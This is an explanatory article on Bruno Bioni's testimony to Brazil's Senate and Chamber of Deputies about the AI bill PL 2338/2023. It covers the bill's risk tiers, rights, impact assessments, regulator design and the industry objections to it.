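# Bruno Bioni's testimony to the Brazilian Congress on AI regulation

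## What was Congress deciding, and in what role did Bioni speak?

Bruno Bioni is a Brazilian data protection lawyer who helped draft the country's main bill on artificial intelligence and later spoke about it before both houses of the National Congress. The bill, PL 2338/2023 (*projeto de lei*, or bill), sets duties for companies and public bodies that develop or use AI systems, gives rights to the people those systems affect, and provides for authorities to enforce both. Bioni appeared before a Senate committee on 17 October 2023. The Senate passed the bill on 10 December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, where he appeared before a committee on 10 June 2025.

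By the first of those dates, the Chamber had already voted for an AI bill, PL 21/2020, and Congress was mainly deciding what kind of law to have. It could pass a short statement of principles that left the detail to regulators, courts and companies, or a longer text that set out rights, procedures and penalties.

### How the Senate came to write its own bill

Deputy Eduardo Bismarck introduced PL 21/2020, and the Chamber passed it in September 2021 under an urgency procedure, which shortens the usual committee stages. Ricardo Villas Bôas Cueva, a justice of the Superior Tribunal de Justiça (a national high court), described the bill at a Senate seminar on 9 June 2022, officially transcribed in Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022). It consisted mainly of general principles. It aimed to encourage innovation, favoured self-regulation, and put human beings and their fundamental rights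 at the centre. It borrowed the idea that rules should depend on risk from the European Union's proposal, but it included no outright bans and did not define high risk in advance. It also borrowed a decentralised model from the United States, in which various existing agencies step in where needed and no single body supervises all AI. Civil liability would depend on fault, so an injured person would normally have to show that someone had acted wrongly.

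Cueva thought the bill's critics had a point because its rules were vague and gave little guidance on applying them to actual cases, and because the liability rule, the most disputed part, went against the trend in other countries. Cueva was by then chairing the body the Senate had set up to write a replacement, so this account is not neutral, though it is specific.

According to the law firm BMA, parts of civil society and some jurists also objected that the Chamber had moved too fast and without hearings or public consultation. But Fabricio da Mota Alves, who sat on the same drafting body as Cueva, spoke at the October 2023 hearing of several public hearings in the Chamber (transcript in Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2023). The urgency procedure supports the complaint about speed, but not the one about hearings and consultation.

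On 17 February 2022, Senate president Rodrigo Pacheco created the Commission of Jurists, a body of 18 legal experts. Cueva chaired it, and Laura Schertel Mendes, a law professor at the University of Brasília, was its rapporteur, the member who writes the report. According to Senado Federal's *Relatório Final* (2022), the commission's final report, the jurists had to prepare a substitute text, meaning a full replacement of the wording, for the Chamber's bill, PL 21/2020, and two Senate bills, PL 5051/2019 and PL 872/2021. They began on 30 March 2022 with 120 days to finish, and later received another 120.

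They spent much of the first few months listening. Over four days in April and May 2022, they heard more than 50 speakers in 12 panels, which lasted more than 30 hours in total. They also collected 102 written submissions and held a two-day international seminar in June. Most speakers at the hearings wanted something more concrete than a declaration of principles, but the lawyer Ana Paula Bialer argued for a law of principles and advised against spelling out rights in detail. João Paulo Cândia Veiga, a political scientist at the University of São Paulo, warned against haste when most developed countries still had no AI law.

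The Commission approved its report unanimously on 1 December 2022. Pacheco then introduced the draft as a separate bill, PL 2338/2023, although the jurists had written it to replace the three existing bills. PL 21/2020 therefore remained pending, and senators in 2023 had competing texts to consider. At the October hearing, Alves complained that people had begun to treat the two bills as opposed, when the jurists had worked from the Chamber's text and tried to improve it.

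### Rules that follow risk, and rights that people can use

The jurists wrote that their draft was meant to reconcile two approaches to regulation.

Risk-based regulation sets stricter rules for uses of AI that could do more harm. As an example, Schertel told senators that a spam filter calls for light rules, while facial recognition that can lead to someone's arrest calls for strict ones.

Rights-based regulation gives people affected by AI rights that they can invoke themselves. For instance, if a bank rejects a loan application because of an automated score, the applicant could ask what criteria the system used and contest the decision.

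Risk-based and rights-based approaches can conflict. In Senado Federal's *Notas Taquigráficas* (2022), the transcript of the seminar's second day, Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, explained that simply weighing risks against benefits puts efficiency on the same level as human rights, while an assessment that starts from rights doesn't let a merely economic interest outweigh them. Eike Gräf of the European Commission, speaking later that morning, saw less of a conflict. Gräf described the EU's proposed AI law as both risk-based and rights-based, because the documents that makers of high-risk systems must keep also help authorities enforce people's existing rights.

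The jurists' draft applies the combination in steps. Anyone dealing with an AI system has basic rights, such as the right to information. If a system significantly affects a person, legally or otherwise, that person gains stronger rights, including the right to contest the result and to have a human intervene. Companies must have some internal governance for all systems and more for high-risk systems, which the draft allows. The draft forbids systems that pose excessive risk, such as social scoring, where a universal grade decides a person's access to goods, services and public programmes.

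The draft also required an algorithmic impact assessment for high-risk systems, a documented study of the risks a system poses to people and the measures taken to address those risks. It provided for a public database of these assessments, with protection for trade secrets.

The jurists' draft differed most clearly from PL 21/2020, the Chamber's bill, on sanctions and liability. Raquel Lima Saraiva of IP.rec, a law and technology research institute in Recife, had told the jurists that the Chamber's bill contained no sanctions. Their draft allowed fines of up to 2% of a company's Brazilian revenue, capped at R$50 million per infraction, and let the authority suspend a system. It also replaced the Chamber's fault-based liability rule. Suppliers and operators would be liable for damage from high-risk systems whether or not they were at fault, and for other systems they would be presumed at fault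 unless they proved otherwise.

### What the two committees had to do

Bioni spoke to two committees with different jobs. The first was the CTIA, the Senate's temporary internal committee on AI. The Senate approved its creation on 15 August 2023, according to RedeGN's opinion article *Marco regulatório da inteligência artificial no Brasil*. At least four AI bills were before the Senate at the time, by the article's count: PL 2338/2023, PL 21/2020 and the two older Senate bills. The CTIA had up to 120 days to examine the bills connected with the jurists' report and any new ones on the subject, so a witness in October 2023 could still hope to influence which text senators would build on.

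The second was the special committee that the Chamber set up in May 2025, with Luísa Canziani as chair and Aguinaldo Ribeiro as rapporteur. It had to give an opinion on a single bill, PL 2338/2023, which the Senate had already approved. Deputies could amend the bill, but under Brazil's constitution it would then go back to the Senate.

The special committee's work plan, *Plano de Trabalho* (Câmara dos Deputados, 2025), lists ten hearings between 10 June and 9 September 2025, followed by regional seminars and an international one. The rapporteur's opinion was due by 25 November, with debate and a vote by December. Most hearings had a specific subject, such as copyright, infrastructure or the use of AI in public services. Bioni spoke at the first hearing, on definitions of AI and the advantages and drawbacks of different regulatory models.

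### How a hearing works

A hearing of this kind is closer to a series of short talks than to a cross-examination. A legislator requests it, and the committee has to approve the request. Eduardo Gomes, the CTIA's rapporteur, requested the October 2023 hearing. The vote on a request can be very quick. At the jurists' first hearing, on 28 April 2022, Cueva asked those in favour of a request to stay as they were, paused, and declared it approved (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2022).

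The chair announces the order of speakers, who attend in person or by video. In October 2023 each had about ten minutes, with some leeway. The jurists had allowed 15 minutes per speaker in 2022, with half an hour of debate after each panel. Members of the public can send in questions by telephone or through e-Cidadania, the Senate's participation website. Gomes read out some of these just before Bioni's turn and let the speakers choose which to answer, either in their talks or afterwards through the committee's staff. The Chamber's special committee planned its panels to mix civil society, government, academia and business, and took some of the names from deputies' requests.

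The Senate publishes an official transcript, so readers can check what a witness said almost word for word. It is much harder to tell what legislators thought of the testimony. They may ask questions or comment, but they have no duty to reply, and the chair can close the session without debate, so silence is not evidence of agreement or rejection. Witnesses have a limit of ten minutes, which is enough to defend the design of a bill but hardly enough to go through it article by article.

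### Bioni as drafter, witness and director

OECD's *Bruno Bioni*, a speaker's biography, lists a master's degree and a doctorate from the University of São Paulo and a seat on the National Data Protection Council, which advises on data protection policy. Bioni also co-founded and directs Data Privacy Brasil, which has a research association and a school. This background gave Bioni three roles in the debate on the AI bill that are easy to confuse.

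One of Bioni's roles was as a member of the Commission of Jurists, and his share of its work is fairly well documented. On 18 May 2022, after the public hearings, the Commission divided the drafting among five subgroups, and Bioni coordinated the one on risk categories and algorithmic impact assessment. Two researchers from Data Privacy Brasil, Marina Garrote and Paula Guedes, assisted. Miriam Wimmer coordinated the subgroup on rights and governance rules, and Danilo Doneda the one on oversight. Every member could contribute to every subgroup, so these assignments do not show who wrote which article, but they do suggest that Bioni had first-hand knowledge of the risk provisions.

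Bioni took part in the Commission's own hearings as a member, not a witness. Senado Federal's *Ata da 5ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), the minutes and transcript for 13 May, records Bioni among the members following by video. At the international seminar on 10 June, Bioni chaired the panel on regulatory techniques and the risk-based approach and introduced speakers from the European Commission, a privacy research group and a technology industry association.

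The witnesses from Data Privacy Brasil in 2022 were people other than Bioni, and their arguments differed. Rafael Zanatta, of the research association, wanted the law to impose positive obligations. Renato Leite Monteiro, who was also at Twitter, warned against creating extra barriers for newcomers to the market. Maria Cecília Oliveira Gomes, who taught at the school, made the argument closest to Bioni's later subject. According to Senado Federal's *Ata da 3ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas* (2022), she said the bills then before the Senate mentioned reducing risk but created no procedure for doing it. She asked the jurists to include impact assessments that focus on people's rights and take place while a system is still in development.

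The final draft contained a whole section on impact assessment, but there is too little evidence to trace it to Oliveira Gomes through Bioni's subgroup. The jurists said they included it because the tool was prominent in American and European regulation, and other witnesses had also raised impact assessment.

The Commission had finished its work in December 2022. Bioni spoke in 2023 and 2025 as an invited witness, with no vote and no control over the text.

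Bioni also spoke as the head of an organisation with a stake in the debate. Senator Marcos Pontes, who opened the October 2023 hearing, introduced Bioni as founding director of Data Privacy Brasil and did not mention the Commission, though Schertel did soon afterwards. Not everything the organisation publishes states Bioni's views, so Bioni's testimony, Bioni's articles and the organisation's papers need to be treated as separate evidence. For example, Data Privacy Brasil (2025), a study of the special committee's hearings, carries a notice that it is an academic analysis and does not express even the organisation's institutional position.

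Bioni's role as a drafter matters most for reading the 2023 testimony. In October 2023 Bioni was explaining and defending the text as one of its drafters, and the other four speakers that afternoon had also sat on the Commission. The choice of speakers was not necessarily slanted, since the session was meant to discuss the jurists' report and the CTIA had planned hearings with other sectors for the same week. But Bioni's role makes the testimony good evidence of what the drafters were trying to do, especially on risk, and much weaker evidence that their bill was better than the alternatives. The situation was a little different in June 2025, because the deputies were considering the Senate's version of the bill, which was no longer simply the jurists' draft.

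## What did Bioni argue before the Senate, and how did senators reply?

Bruno Bioni spoke by video at the CTIA's hearing of 17 October 2023, as the third of five witnesses. According to the official transcript, Senado Federal's *5ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023), he defended the design of PL 2338/2023, asked senators to adopt it as their starting text and suggested one improvement. No senator questioned him on the substance. Only Eduardo Gomes, the committee's rapporteur, replied, and he spoke mostly about the bill's critics.

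Bioni cited no article numbers, so checking his claims requires reading the bill. The jurists' draft is in their final report, from the Senado Federal. Pacheco (2023) kept the draft's articles on rights, risk, company duties and the regulator almost word for word in *Projeto de Lei N° 2338, de 2023*.

### Why principles need procedures

Supporters of PL 21/2020 wanted a law based on principles and thought PL 2338/2023 was too detailed to be one. Bioni argued that a law with minimum procedures is still based on principles, and that including procedures is a more serious way to uphold them, because nobody could apply the principles otherwise. For example, he said that a principle against discrimination would achieve nothing unless the law also provided for explanation, transparency or algorithmic impact assessments.

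The bill works roughly this way. Article 3 lists non-discrimination as a principle, and article 12 bans discrimination, including the use of criteria that look neutral but put a particular group at a disadvantage. Someone who suspects such treatment can ask for the criteria and main factors behind a decision. The company must answer free of charge, in language the person can understand, within 15 days, or 30 in complex cases. If the decision has a significant effect, the person can also contest it and ask for human review. Some of the procedure is still missing because article 32 leaves the regulator to write detailed rules on exercising these rights and preparing impact assessments.

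Bioni's argument is a reason against a law that contains only principles, but it doesn't establish how much procedure to add. Marcos Pontes, the CTIA's vice-chair, agreed that the law should deal with risks. But at a later hearing, on 1 July 2024, he argued that the statute should contain only what would still hold in five or ten years, with the rest kept somewhere easier to update (transcript in Senado Federal's *17ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024)).

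Bioni also said that discussions in the European Union, UNESCO and the OECD all pointed towards regulation with at least some procedure for rights and duties. This was only partly true. The EU was negotiating a binding law, but Schertel had just described UNESCO's text as a recommendation and the OECD's as guidelines. On 7 November 2023, three weeks after the hearing, a coalition of technology and business associations drew the opposite conclusion in an open letter, *Carta Aberta da Coalizão pela Inovação & Responsabilidade em Inteligência Artificial*. They wrote that the United Kingdom, Japan, Singapore and Australia had chosen principles, guidelines and voluntary agreements until the international direction became clearer.

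### Forbidden risks and duties that depend on context

Bioni called combining risk-based and rights-based regulation a difficult equation, and explained how the bill tried to solve it. He said some risks are not negotiable because they threaten rights essential to the social contract. He gave cognitive manipulation and the addiction of children and adolescents as examples from the bill.

Article 14 is narrower than this suggests. It forbids subliminal techniques that lead people to endanger their health or safety or to act against the law's founding values. It also forbids systems that exploit weaknesses linked to age or disability to get the same result. A product designed to addict children might fall under that rule, but the article mentions neither children nor addiction. The ban on social scoring covers only illegitimate or disproportionate scoring by public authorities.

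Bioni had also cited illegal arrests through facial recognition as a harm that AI was already causing. Article 15 of the bill allowed police to use this technology for continuous remote biometric identification in public spaces only if a specific federal law permitted it and a court authorised it. They could use it to prosecute crimes with a maximum sentence above two years, to search for victims or missing people, or to deal with a crime in progress. The federal law would have to require an official to review the system's match before acting against anyone.

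Bioni said the duty of care for uses that the bill allows should depend on the context. He compared two uses of the same technology, which companies might train with the same technical parameters. One filters and evaluates CVs, which affects a person's access to the job market. The other simply runs a chatbot on a website.

Under article 13 of the original bill, the supplier of any AI system must assess its level of risk before release. Article 17 lists the recruitment, filtering and evaluation of candidates as high risk, which covers CV screening. A chatbot that answers questions about a shop's opening hours is not on the list.

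| Duty or right | CV screening | Simple website chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment before release (art. 13) | Yes | Yes, and the supplier must keep a record of it |
| Information before use, including that the process is automated (art. 7) | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation on request (art. 8) | Yes | Yes, for decisions, predictions and recommendations |
| Contestation and human review (arts. 9 and 10) | Yes, since a rejection can significantly affect the applicant | Usually no |
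| Basic governance, such as data management and security (art. 19) | Yes | Yes |
| Detailed documentation, automatic logs, reliability tests, extra measures against bias, human oversight (art. 20) | Yes | No |
| Algorithmic impact assessment (arts. 22 to 26) | Yes | No |
| Liability for damage (art. 27) | Regardless of fault | Fault presumed unless the company shows otherwise |

The heaviest extra duty for CV screening is the impact assessment. A team with technical, scientific and legal knowledge would have to record the foreseeable risks, how many people might be harmed and how seriously, and the results of tests, with special attention to discrimination. It would also have to justify any remaining risk. The company would share the assessment with the regulator, publish its conclusions except for trade secrets, and update it throughout the system's life, with some form of public consultation.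 The people overseeing the system would also have to be able to ignore or reverse its result, or stop the system.

Much of this depends on companies assessing themselves. The supplier makes the initial classification. The team that assesses the impact must be functionally independent, but it can be in-house unless the regulator requires an external one. Thiago Sombra, another of the jurists, presented this to senators as a strength, calling the bill a model of co-regulation (rule-making shared between the state and companies) and the impact assessment its main example. The regulator could still overrule a supplier's classification and penalise a false or incomplete one.

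Bioni's contrast therefore holds up well for company duties but less well for individual rights. Nine days after his speech, Marcela Mattiuzzo of Ibrac, an institute that studies competition, consumer affairs and international trade, told the CTIA that the bill gave people the same rights at every level of risk, with no guidance on how to adapt them (transcript in Senado Federal's *11ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023)). This was true of the rights to information and explanation. A visitor who gets a product recommendation from a chatbot could demand an explanation on the same terms as a rejected job applicant. But she overlooked that the rights to contestation and human review apply only where the effect on the person is significant.

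### Who decides what counts as high risk

Bioni told senators that the bill, unlike the other proposals under discussion, expressly allowed risk levels to be reclassified, and that business, civil society and academia would have to be involved. He thought this mattered because outside interests could more easily capture a regulator that made such decisions alone.

Article 18 supports part of the claim. The regulator can add uses to the forbidden or high-risk lists that meet at least one of nine criteria, such as large scale, effects on a vulnerable group, or harm that is hard to reverse. The regulator must first consult the relevant sector regulator, hold a public consultation and a public hearing, and analyse the likely impact of the change. Business, civil society and academia could all take part, but the article doesn't name them or guarantee them a role.

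The text differs from the speech in two other ways. Article 18 covers identifying new cases, so it is unclear whether the regulator could also move a use to a lower level. Article 13 lets the regulator reclassify individual systems more quickly, after notifying the company and without public consultation.

At the July 2024 hearing, Pontes described the alternative he preferred, an amendment that would create a committee of regulators, civil society, business, academia and scientists to update the risk tables periodically. He said that something that is high risk today could be low risk tomorrow, and vice versa. The committee would have guaranteed the participation that Bioni said the bill provided.

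Patricia Peck, a member of the National Cybersecurity Committee, raised the opposite worry at the same hearing. Companies invest in AI for the medium and long term, she said, and a system that moves to a stricter category brings new costs or may even become illegal. She was discussing a later text by Gomes, but her concern also applies to the original bill. The kind of flexibility Bioni praised makes regulation less predictable, which he did not discuss.

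### A coordinating authority and its own accountability

Bioni wanted at least one authority with an overview of AI to set minimum standards for every sector, including basic duties to provide information. He warned senators against the "trap" of treating such a coordinating authority as a rival to decentralised regulation. Sector regulators could raise the minimum standards to suit their own fields. A health regulator, for instance, might require extra tests for diagnostic software.

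The bill contained most of what such a system needs. The executive branch would designate the authority, which would be the central body for applying the law and would run a permanent forum with sector regulators. But Bioni's description of a common minimum that each sector can build on is partly an interpretation. Article 34 requires the authorities to coordinate but has no rule for resolving disagreements between them.

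The associations behind the November letter wanted sector regulators to lead. They noted that ANAC, the civil aviation agency, had issued 4,098 resolutions and ordinances between 2006 and 2023, and suggested that it was best able to regulate AI in aviation. Bioni could have agreed with much of this, since the bill left ANAC its role. The deeper disagreement was over the bill's risk tiers, because the associations wanted central principles and guidelines with no risk categories set in advance.

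Two days after Bioni spoke, the ANPD's representative, Lucas Borges de Carvalho, asked for the agency to have a central role, according to Senado Federal's *7ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2023). He argued that many of the bill's high-risk uses involve personal data, and that separate rules for AI and data protection could conflict. Bioni had argued that a coordinator was needed but had not said which body it should be.

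Bioni's one concrete suggestion for improving the bill was that senators could define the future regulator's own duties of accountability more clearly, which he said would benefit business as well as civil society. He did not say which duties he would add. The original text gave little detail on this subject. Article 32 required annual reports on the authority's activities but did not set out what they should contain or who should receive them. Other articles required public consultation before new regulations and advance publication of the method for calculating penalties, but these rules deal more with how the authority makes decisions than with how it answers for them afterwards.

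### Why senators should start from this text

Bioni used the LGPD, Brazil's data protection law, as a model for how Congress should legislate on AI. He said the data protection debate had been stuck until people broadly agreed to work from the executive's bill, which was in line with discussions abroad. Business, civil society and academia could then refine it. The result was imperfect, he said, but Congress had made progress. He thought the AI debate had reached the same point, and that PL 2338/2023 had to be the starting text because it continued the work begun in the Chamber.

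Fabricio da Mota Alves, who had advised on the LGPD in Congress, gave some support for this earlier in the hearing. He had kept the documents that different sectors submitted, and saw their technical arguments clearly improve between 2015 and 2018, when the LGPD became law. His account also shows how long the process took, since discussion had begun in the early 2000s.

The LGPD is a stronger argument for agreeing on a single text than for agreeing on this particular text. The associations asked the CTIA to take PL 21/2020 into account, saying that it too was a starting point, for the sector authorities. They also used the point about international alignment to argue for delay. The EU proposal, which they saw as the main inspiration for PL 2338/2023, was still under negotiation, so they wanted senators to extend the committee's work and wait for the G7's Hiroshima Process on AI and for new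 international technical standards.

### Trust, innovation and investment

Bioni called it his main message that regulation is not against innovation. He compared innovation to a marathon rather than a 100-metre sprint. Without a minimum of guarantees, people would lose trust in economic exchanges generally and in AI itself, and adoption would suffer. (The transcript has him saying that rights and duties "will not" strengthen trust, but the rest of the passage makes sense only without the "not".)

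He offered no evidence for this link, and he left out the parts of the bill most directly meant to help innovators. Articles 38 to 41 allowed regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test new systems under the regulator's supervision but remain liable for damage. Article 32 let the regulator set different conditions for small companies and startups. Article 42 gave research organisations, journalists, museums, archives and libraries a copyright exception for text and data mining, and extended it to others under further conditions.

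Juliano Maranhão, who spoke next, argued that neither PL 21/2020 (the Chamber's bill, which the transcript calls "2.120") nor PL 2338/2023 had specific rules to remove the institutional barriers to investment in Brazil. Defenders of PL 21/2020 said that the other bill's detailed rules could block investment, while defenders of PL 2338/2023 said that a generic law gave investors no legal certainty.

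He thought this mattered more because of foundation models, the large general models that other companies adapt for their own products. Developing one could cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Brazil had to decide whether it wanted to build such models, perhaps in Portuguese, or only apply models built by others. He proposed more flexible public procurement of AI, public funds for computing power, datasets and specialist training, and easier cooperation between universities and industry. He also wanted to expand the sandbox rules.

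Maranhão did not dispute that rights build trust, but he argued that trust alone would not pay for computing power or change procurement rules. His argument carried some weight because he had helped draft the bill and admitted that the jurists had considered rules of this kind and left them out. He also directed an institute that runs a forum on responsible AI with Brazilian industry, so he had reason to know the industry's concerns and perhaps to share them.

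The associations' letter was much harsher. They wrote that the liability and penalty rules of PL 2338/2023 would make Brazil's regime one of the most rigid and restrictive in the world, and could drive away research and development. Here they cited a news article about European companies' objections to the EU's rules, a ranking of countries by AI investment and use, and a British policy paper, but they did not compare actual provisions.

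Their concern about timing was better founded. The jurists delivered their report only a month after Brazilians first got access to a generative AI platform. The bill covered general-purpose systems in one short paragraph, which required suppliers to include the intended uses in their initial risk assessment. Bioni mentioned generative AI only as something that amplifies disinformation, so his speech did not answer this concern.

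### What Gomes replied

Gomes thanked Bioni and then addressed all the speakers. Drawing on his 23 years in parliament, he said the jurists should keep following the debate until the hearings ended. He said their report had brought "a lot of warning, a lot of observation and absolutely no consequence", and that nobody had come to him with a specific point that needed to change. He had recently talked for five minutes with someone, whom he did not name, who disagreed with the report but could not say what the solution was.

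He said he was not criticising anyone, but that comments had been very generic and the committee was heading for a vote. The jurists were welcome to respond at any time if specific objections came up, and could pass on to the committee's staff any requests for changes they already knew about.

This helped the jurists in practice by keeping them involved after their formal work had ended. It also fitted Bioni's appeal to improve the bill within its existing design. But Gomes did not say whether he agreed with Bioni on risk, the regulator or the choice of starting text, and he did not take up the suggestion about accountability.

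There was no further exchange. Pontes had opened the hearing by promising questions and debate after the talks, but he left for another commitment before Bioni spoke. After the last talk, Gomes asked whether anyone wanted to comment. Nobody did, and he closed the session after 69 minutes.

### Other Senate hearings on the bill

Bioni's only confirmed speech to the Senate on the bill as an invited witness was at the 17 October hearing. He was not among the speakers announced at the CTIA's hearings of 19 and 26 October 2023 or 1 July 2024. The Senate also debated the bill in its main chamber on 11 June 2024. According to Senado Federal's *76ª Sessão de Debates Temáticos* (2024), the 14 invited speakers included Rafael Zanatta, for Data Privacy Brasil's research association, but not Bioni. The heading of Senado Federal's *22ª reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial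 no Brasil* indicates that the CTIA met at least 22 times, so these lists do not rule out another appearance.

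## What did Bioni argue before the Chamber of Deputies?

Bruno Bioni spoke to the Chamber's special committee on the afternoon of 10 June 2025, but it is unclear which provisions he defended or what deputies asked him. *Audiências Públicas da Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados* (Rodrigues, Novoa and Mendonça, 2025) states that the Chamber's website holds recordings and full transcripts of the committee's hearings, but neither the transcript nor the official summary for 10 June was accessible. The study also leaves out speakers' names when it describes their arguments.

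Bioni's testimony in June is less well documented than the questions he faced, one opponent's arguments, and what he and his organisation wrote over the next three months. He may have told deputies something different from what appears in those later texts.

### The questions and the speakers

In May 2025 the committee's chair, Luísa Canziani, told the news site Congresso em Foco that the Chamber wanted a more technical and pluralistic debate, divided by subject, that would involve developers and business (*Câmara quer nova abordagem para projeto de IA do Senado*, 2025).

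Deputies then proposed witnesses in requests that Capital Digital (2025) published. One request called for four hearings and named Bioni for the third, but gave that panel no subject. Two others were closer to the theme of the 10 June hearing. One contrasted detailed regulation with principles-based regulation, and the other proposed case studies of the United States, the European Union, China and South Korea. Neither named Bioni, but the committee put him on the opening panel.

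The committee gave the speakers five questions:

1. What should Brazil's legislative strategy for AI be?
2. What regulation does Brazil need for AI at this moment?
3. Which AI systems need regulation, and how?
4. What problems is the regulation meant to deal with?
5. Which regulatory models could suit Brazilian conditions?

None of the questions mentions PL 2338/2023. The first and last reopened the choice of model that Bioni had asked senators to settle in 2023, even though the Senate had already passed a complete text.

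Bioni was one of six speakers. The others were Dario Durigan, executive secretary of the Ministry of Finance; Laura Schertel Mendes, who had been the Commission of Jurists' rapporteur; Affonso Nina, president of Brasscom, the information technology companies' association; Andriei Gutierrez, president of ABES, the software companies' association; and Cleber Zanchettin of the Brazilian Computer Society. Abinee's *Agenda do Congresso Nacional* (2025), an electronics industry newsletter, had announced a seventh guest, Luiz Alexandre Reali of the Brazilian AI Observatory, but he is not on the later list of speakers.

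This panel was less friendly than the one in October 2023, when all five witnesses had helped to draft the bill. Of the six witnesses this time, only Bioni and Mendes had helped to draft it, and two of the others represented technology companies. The committee held a second hearing on the same theme a week later, where the speakers included representatives of OpenAI, the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 and the Brazilian AI association ABRIA.

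### Brasscom's case for a lighter law

Nina's slides are available, though he may have said more than they contain. Brasscom's *Conceitos de IA e Modelos de Regulação* (2025) called for a "dynamic and light" model and asked deputies to look beyond Europe, to Japan, India and South Korea. The association argued that AI was changing so quickly that rigid rules could soon be obsolete. It also argued that regulation needs time to mature, and that the EU was already reviewing its own law because the law had hindered technological development.

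Brasscom also thought Brazil already had much of the law it needed. Copyright law, the consumer code and the civil and criminal codes could each deal with the AI problems in their own field. Existing agencies could apply the new law sector by sector, following its general guidelines. The state would have to train people, fund research, encourage investment in infrastructure and open up public data.

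Brasscom wanted legislators to develop the concept of risk further before classifying hypothetical uses, and to consider how likely each risk was to materialise. This is a reasonable objection, because the bill lists whole areas of use as high risk and so initially puts a well-tested recruitment system in the same category as a carelessly built one. The bill distinguishes between them only later, in the impact assessment.

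The argument from foreign models is much less developed. The slides name three countries without describing their rules or identifying any article of PL 2338/2023 that Brasscom would remove. Relying on existing codes also leaves a gap, because civil and criminal courts mostly deal with harm after it happens, while the bill's impact assessments are meant to identify it beforehand.

### Neither Europe nor Texas

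In July 2025, Bioni, Mendes and Virgílio Almeida, a former federal secretary for information technology policy, disputed the claim that the bill imitates Europe. In *Brasil não deve copiar Europa ou Texas para regular IA*, an article for the newspaper Folha de S.Paulo, they said the Senate had produced four substitute texts after its hearings in an effort to build a Brazilian model.

They described the EU's law as more than 200 pages of prescriptive rules at high risk of becoming obsolete, with centralised supervision. The Senate's text, by contrast, relied on existing sector agencies, which the SIA would bring together under the ANPD's coordination. They cited a warning by Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, that rigid rules set in advance may be making Europe less competitive. They therefore accepted much of the industry's criticism of Europe but denied that it applied to Brazil.

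In 2023, Bioni cited the EU's discussions in support of the bill. The 2025 article instead emphasized sovereignty and the differences between Brazil's approach and the EU's.

In the article, Bioni and colleagues overstate that distance in one respect. They wrote that Brazil had chosen to regulate the use of AI *ex post*, or after the fact, while Europe regulates *ex ante*, or in advance. But the Senate's text also regulates in advance, since article 25 requires an impact assessment of every high-risk system before it reaches the market.

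Their description of the risk tiers is more accurate. They wrote that a system controlling irrigation and fertiliser on a farm would not require explanations or an impact assessment, while one that decides who gets social assistance would face stricter requirements. Bioni drew the same contrast in 2023 between CV screening and a website chatbot. The farm example fits the Senate's text better than the chatbot example fitted the original bill, because the right to an explanation now covers only high-risk systems.

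"Texas" in the title stands for deregulation to attract technology companies. The authors' real target was a state law in Goiás, in central Brazil, which some people were promoting as an alternative to the federal bill. They made several specific complaints about it:

- It protects the rights of developers and operators instead of those of the people AI affects.
- It spends two chapters on attracting data centres and hints at simpler environmental rules, without clearly reserving computing capacity for Brazilian companies or universities.
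- It leaves enforcement to a unit under the state's government secretariat, which would be open to political interference.

They argued that a national version would let foreign companies extract Brazil's data and natural resources and sell the country systems unsuited to local conditions. They pointed to faulty facial recognition in Goiás itself.

They cited Pix, Brazil's instant payment system, as evidence that regulation can help innovation. Pix grew out of collaboration between the central bank and financial institutions in a heavily regulated sector. This is an improvement on 2023, when Bioni offered senators no example. But the central bank led the Pix project itself, so its success is a better argument for capable public institutions than for imposing duties on private AI developers.

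Bioni and colleagues ended by asking the Chamber for five improvements: shared data spaces for training AI, a stronger role in the SIA for the competition authority Cade, money for digital literacy and for licensing copyrighted data, support for open and public-interest AI systems, and compulsory periodic reviews of the national AI plan. Most of this is development policy, much closer to what Juliano Maranhão told senators in 2023 was missing than to anything in Bioni's own speech that day. The list does not include Bioni's earlier request for clearer duties of accountability on the regulator.

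### Changes to the bill's wording

Bioni's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, followed with draft amendments in September 2025, in *Contribuições à Comissão Especial de Inteligência Artificial da Câmara dos Deputados*. Its research team wrote the paper collectively for the committee's parliamentary advisers, and Bioni appears in it only as one of the organisation's three directors. Four of the paper's proposals concern the provisions closest to his work on the Commission.

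| Article | Wording passed by the Senate | Change sought |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | A company *may* assess its system's level of risk before release, which counts as good practice. | The company *must* do so, though the ANPD could allow a simpler version. |
| 25 and a new 25-B | An impact assessment covers at least the risks and benefits to fundamental rights, the measures taken and how well they work. The ANPD and sector regulators both set criteria and decide when the public must take part. | The law sets a minimum method. Sector regulators may add rules only after the ANPD has issued general ones. Public participation is compulsory unless the ANPD simplifies or waives it. |
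| 5 | Anyone affected by AI has rights to information, to privacy and data protection, and to freedom from unlawful discrimination. | Add a right to object to the use of personal data for training AI, and a right not to suffer abusive manipulation by AI. |
| 6 | People affected by high-risk systems have rights to explanation, contestation and human review. | Add a right to take part in preliminary and impact assessments, if necessary through civil organisations. |

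The change to article 12 is the easiest to justify. A company that never classifies its system may not find out that it owes a full impact assessment. The original bill required companies to do this classification, and the amendment would restore that requirement. Data Privacy Brasil also argues that the duty would reduce companies' burden, because they would know early whether they needed the full assessment. That may be true of borderline systems, but the maker of a spam filter would only gain an obligation. Even under the Senate's text, a sector regulator can demand a preliminary assessment, and the ANPD can reclassify a system or order a full impact assessment.

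The new article 25-B would set a minimum assessment so that sectors don't have to wait for their own regulators to define one. The paper argues that waiting would delay enforcement and subject companies in different sectors to the rules at different times. A company acting in good faith could even face a penalty for using an inadequate method. The proposed minimum has four stages (preparation, identification of risks, mitigation and monitoring) and a list of what companies must record.

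Data Privacy Brasil says the bill's first version had no adequate method for these assessments. This is hard to reconcile with the jurists' text, which already required most of the same information. The amendment again seems to restore earlier requirements more than it adds new ones.

Both changes fit poorly with the July article. They add checks before release, which the article criticised in Europe, and take power from the sector agencies it praised. The paper's own heading refers to removing those agencies' rule-making powers over the assessment procedure. The changes are more consistent with Bioni's 2023 call for a coordinating authority.

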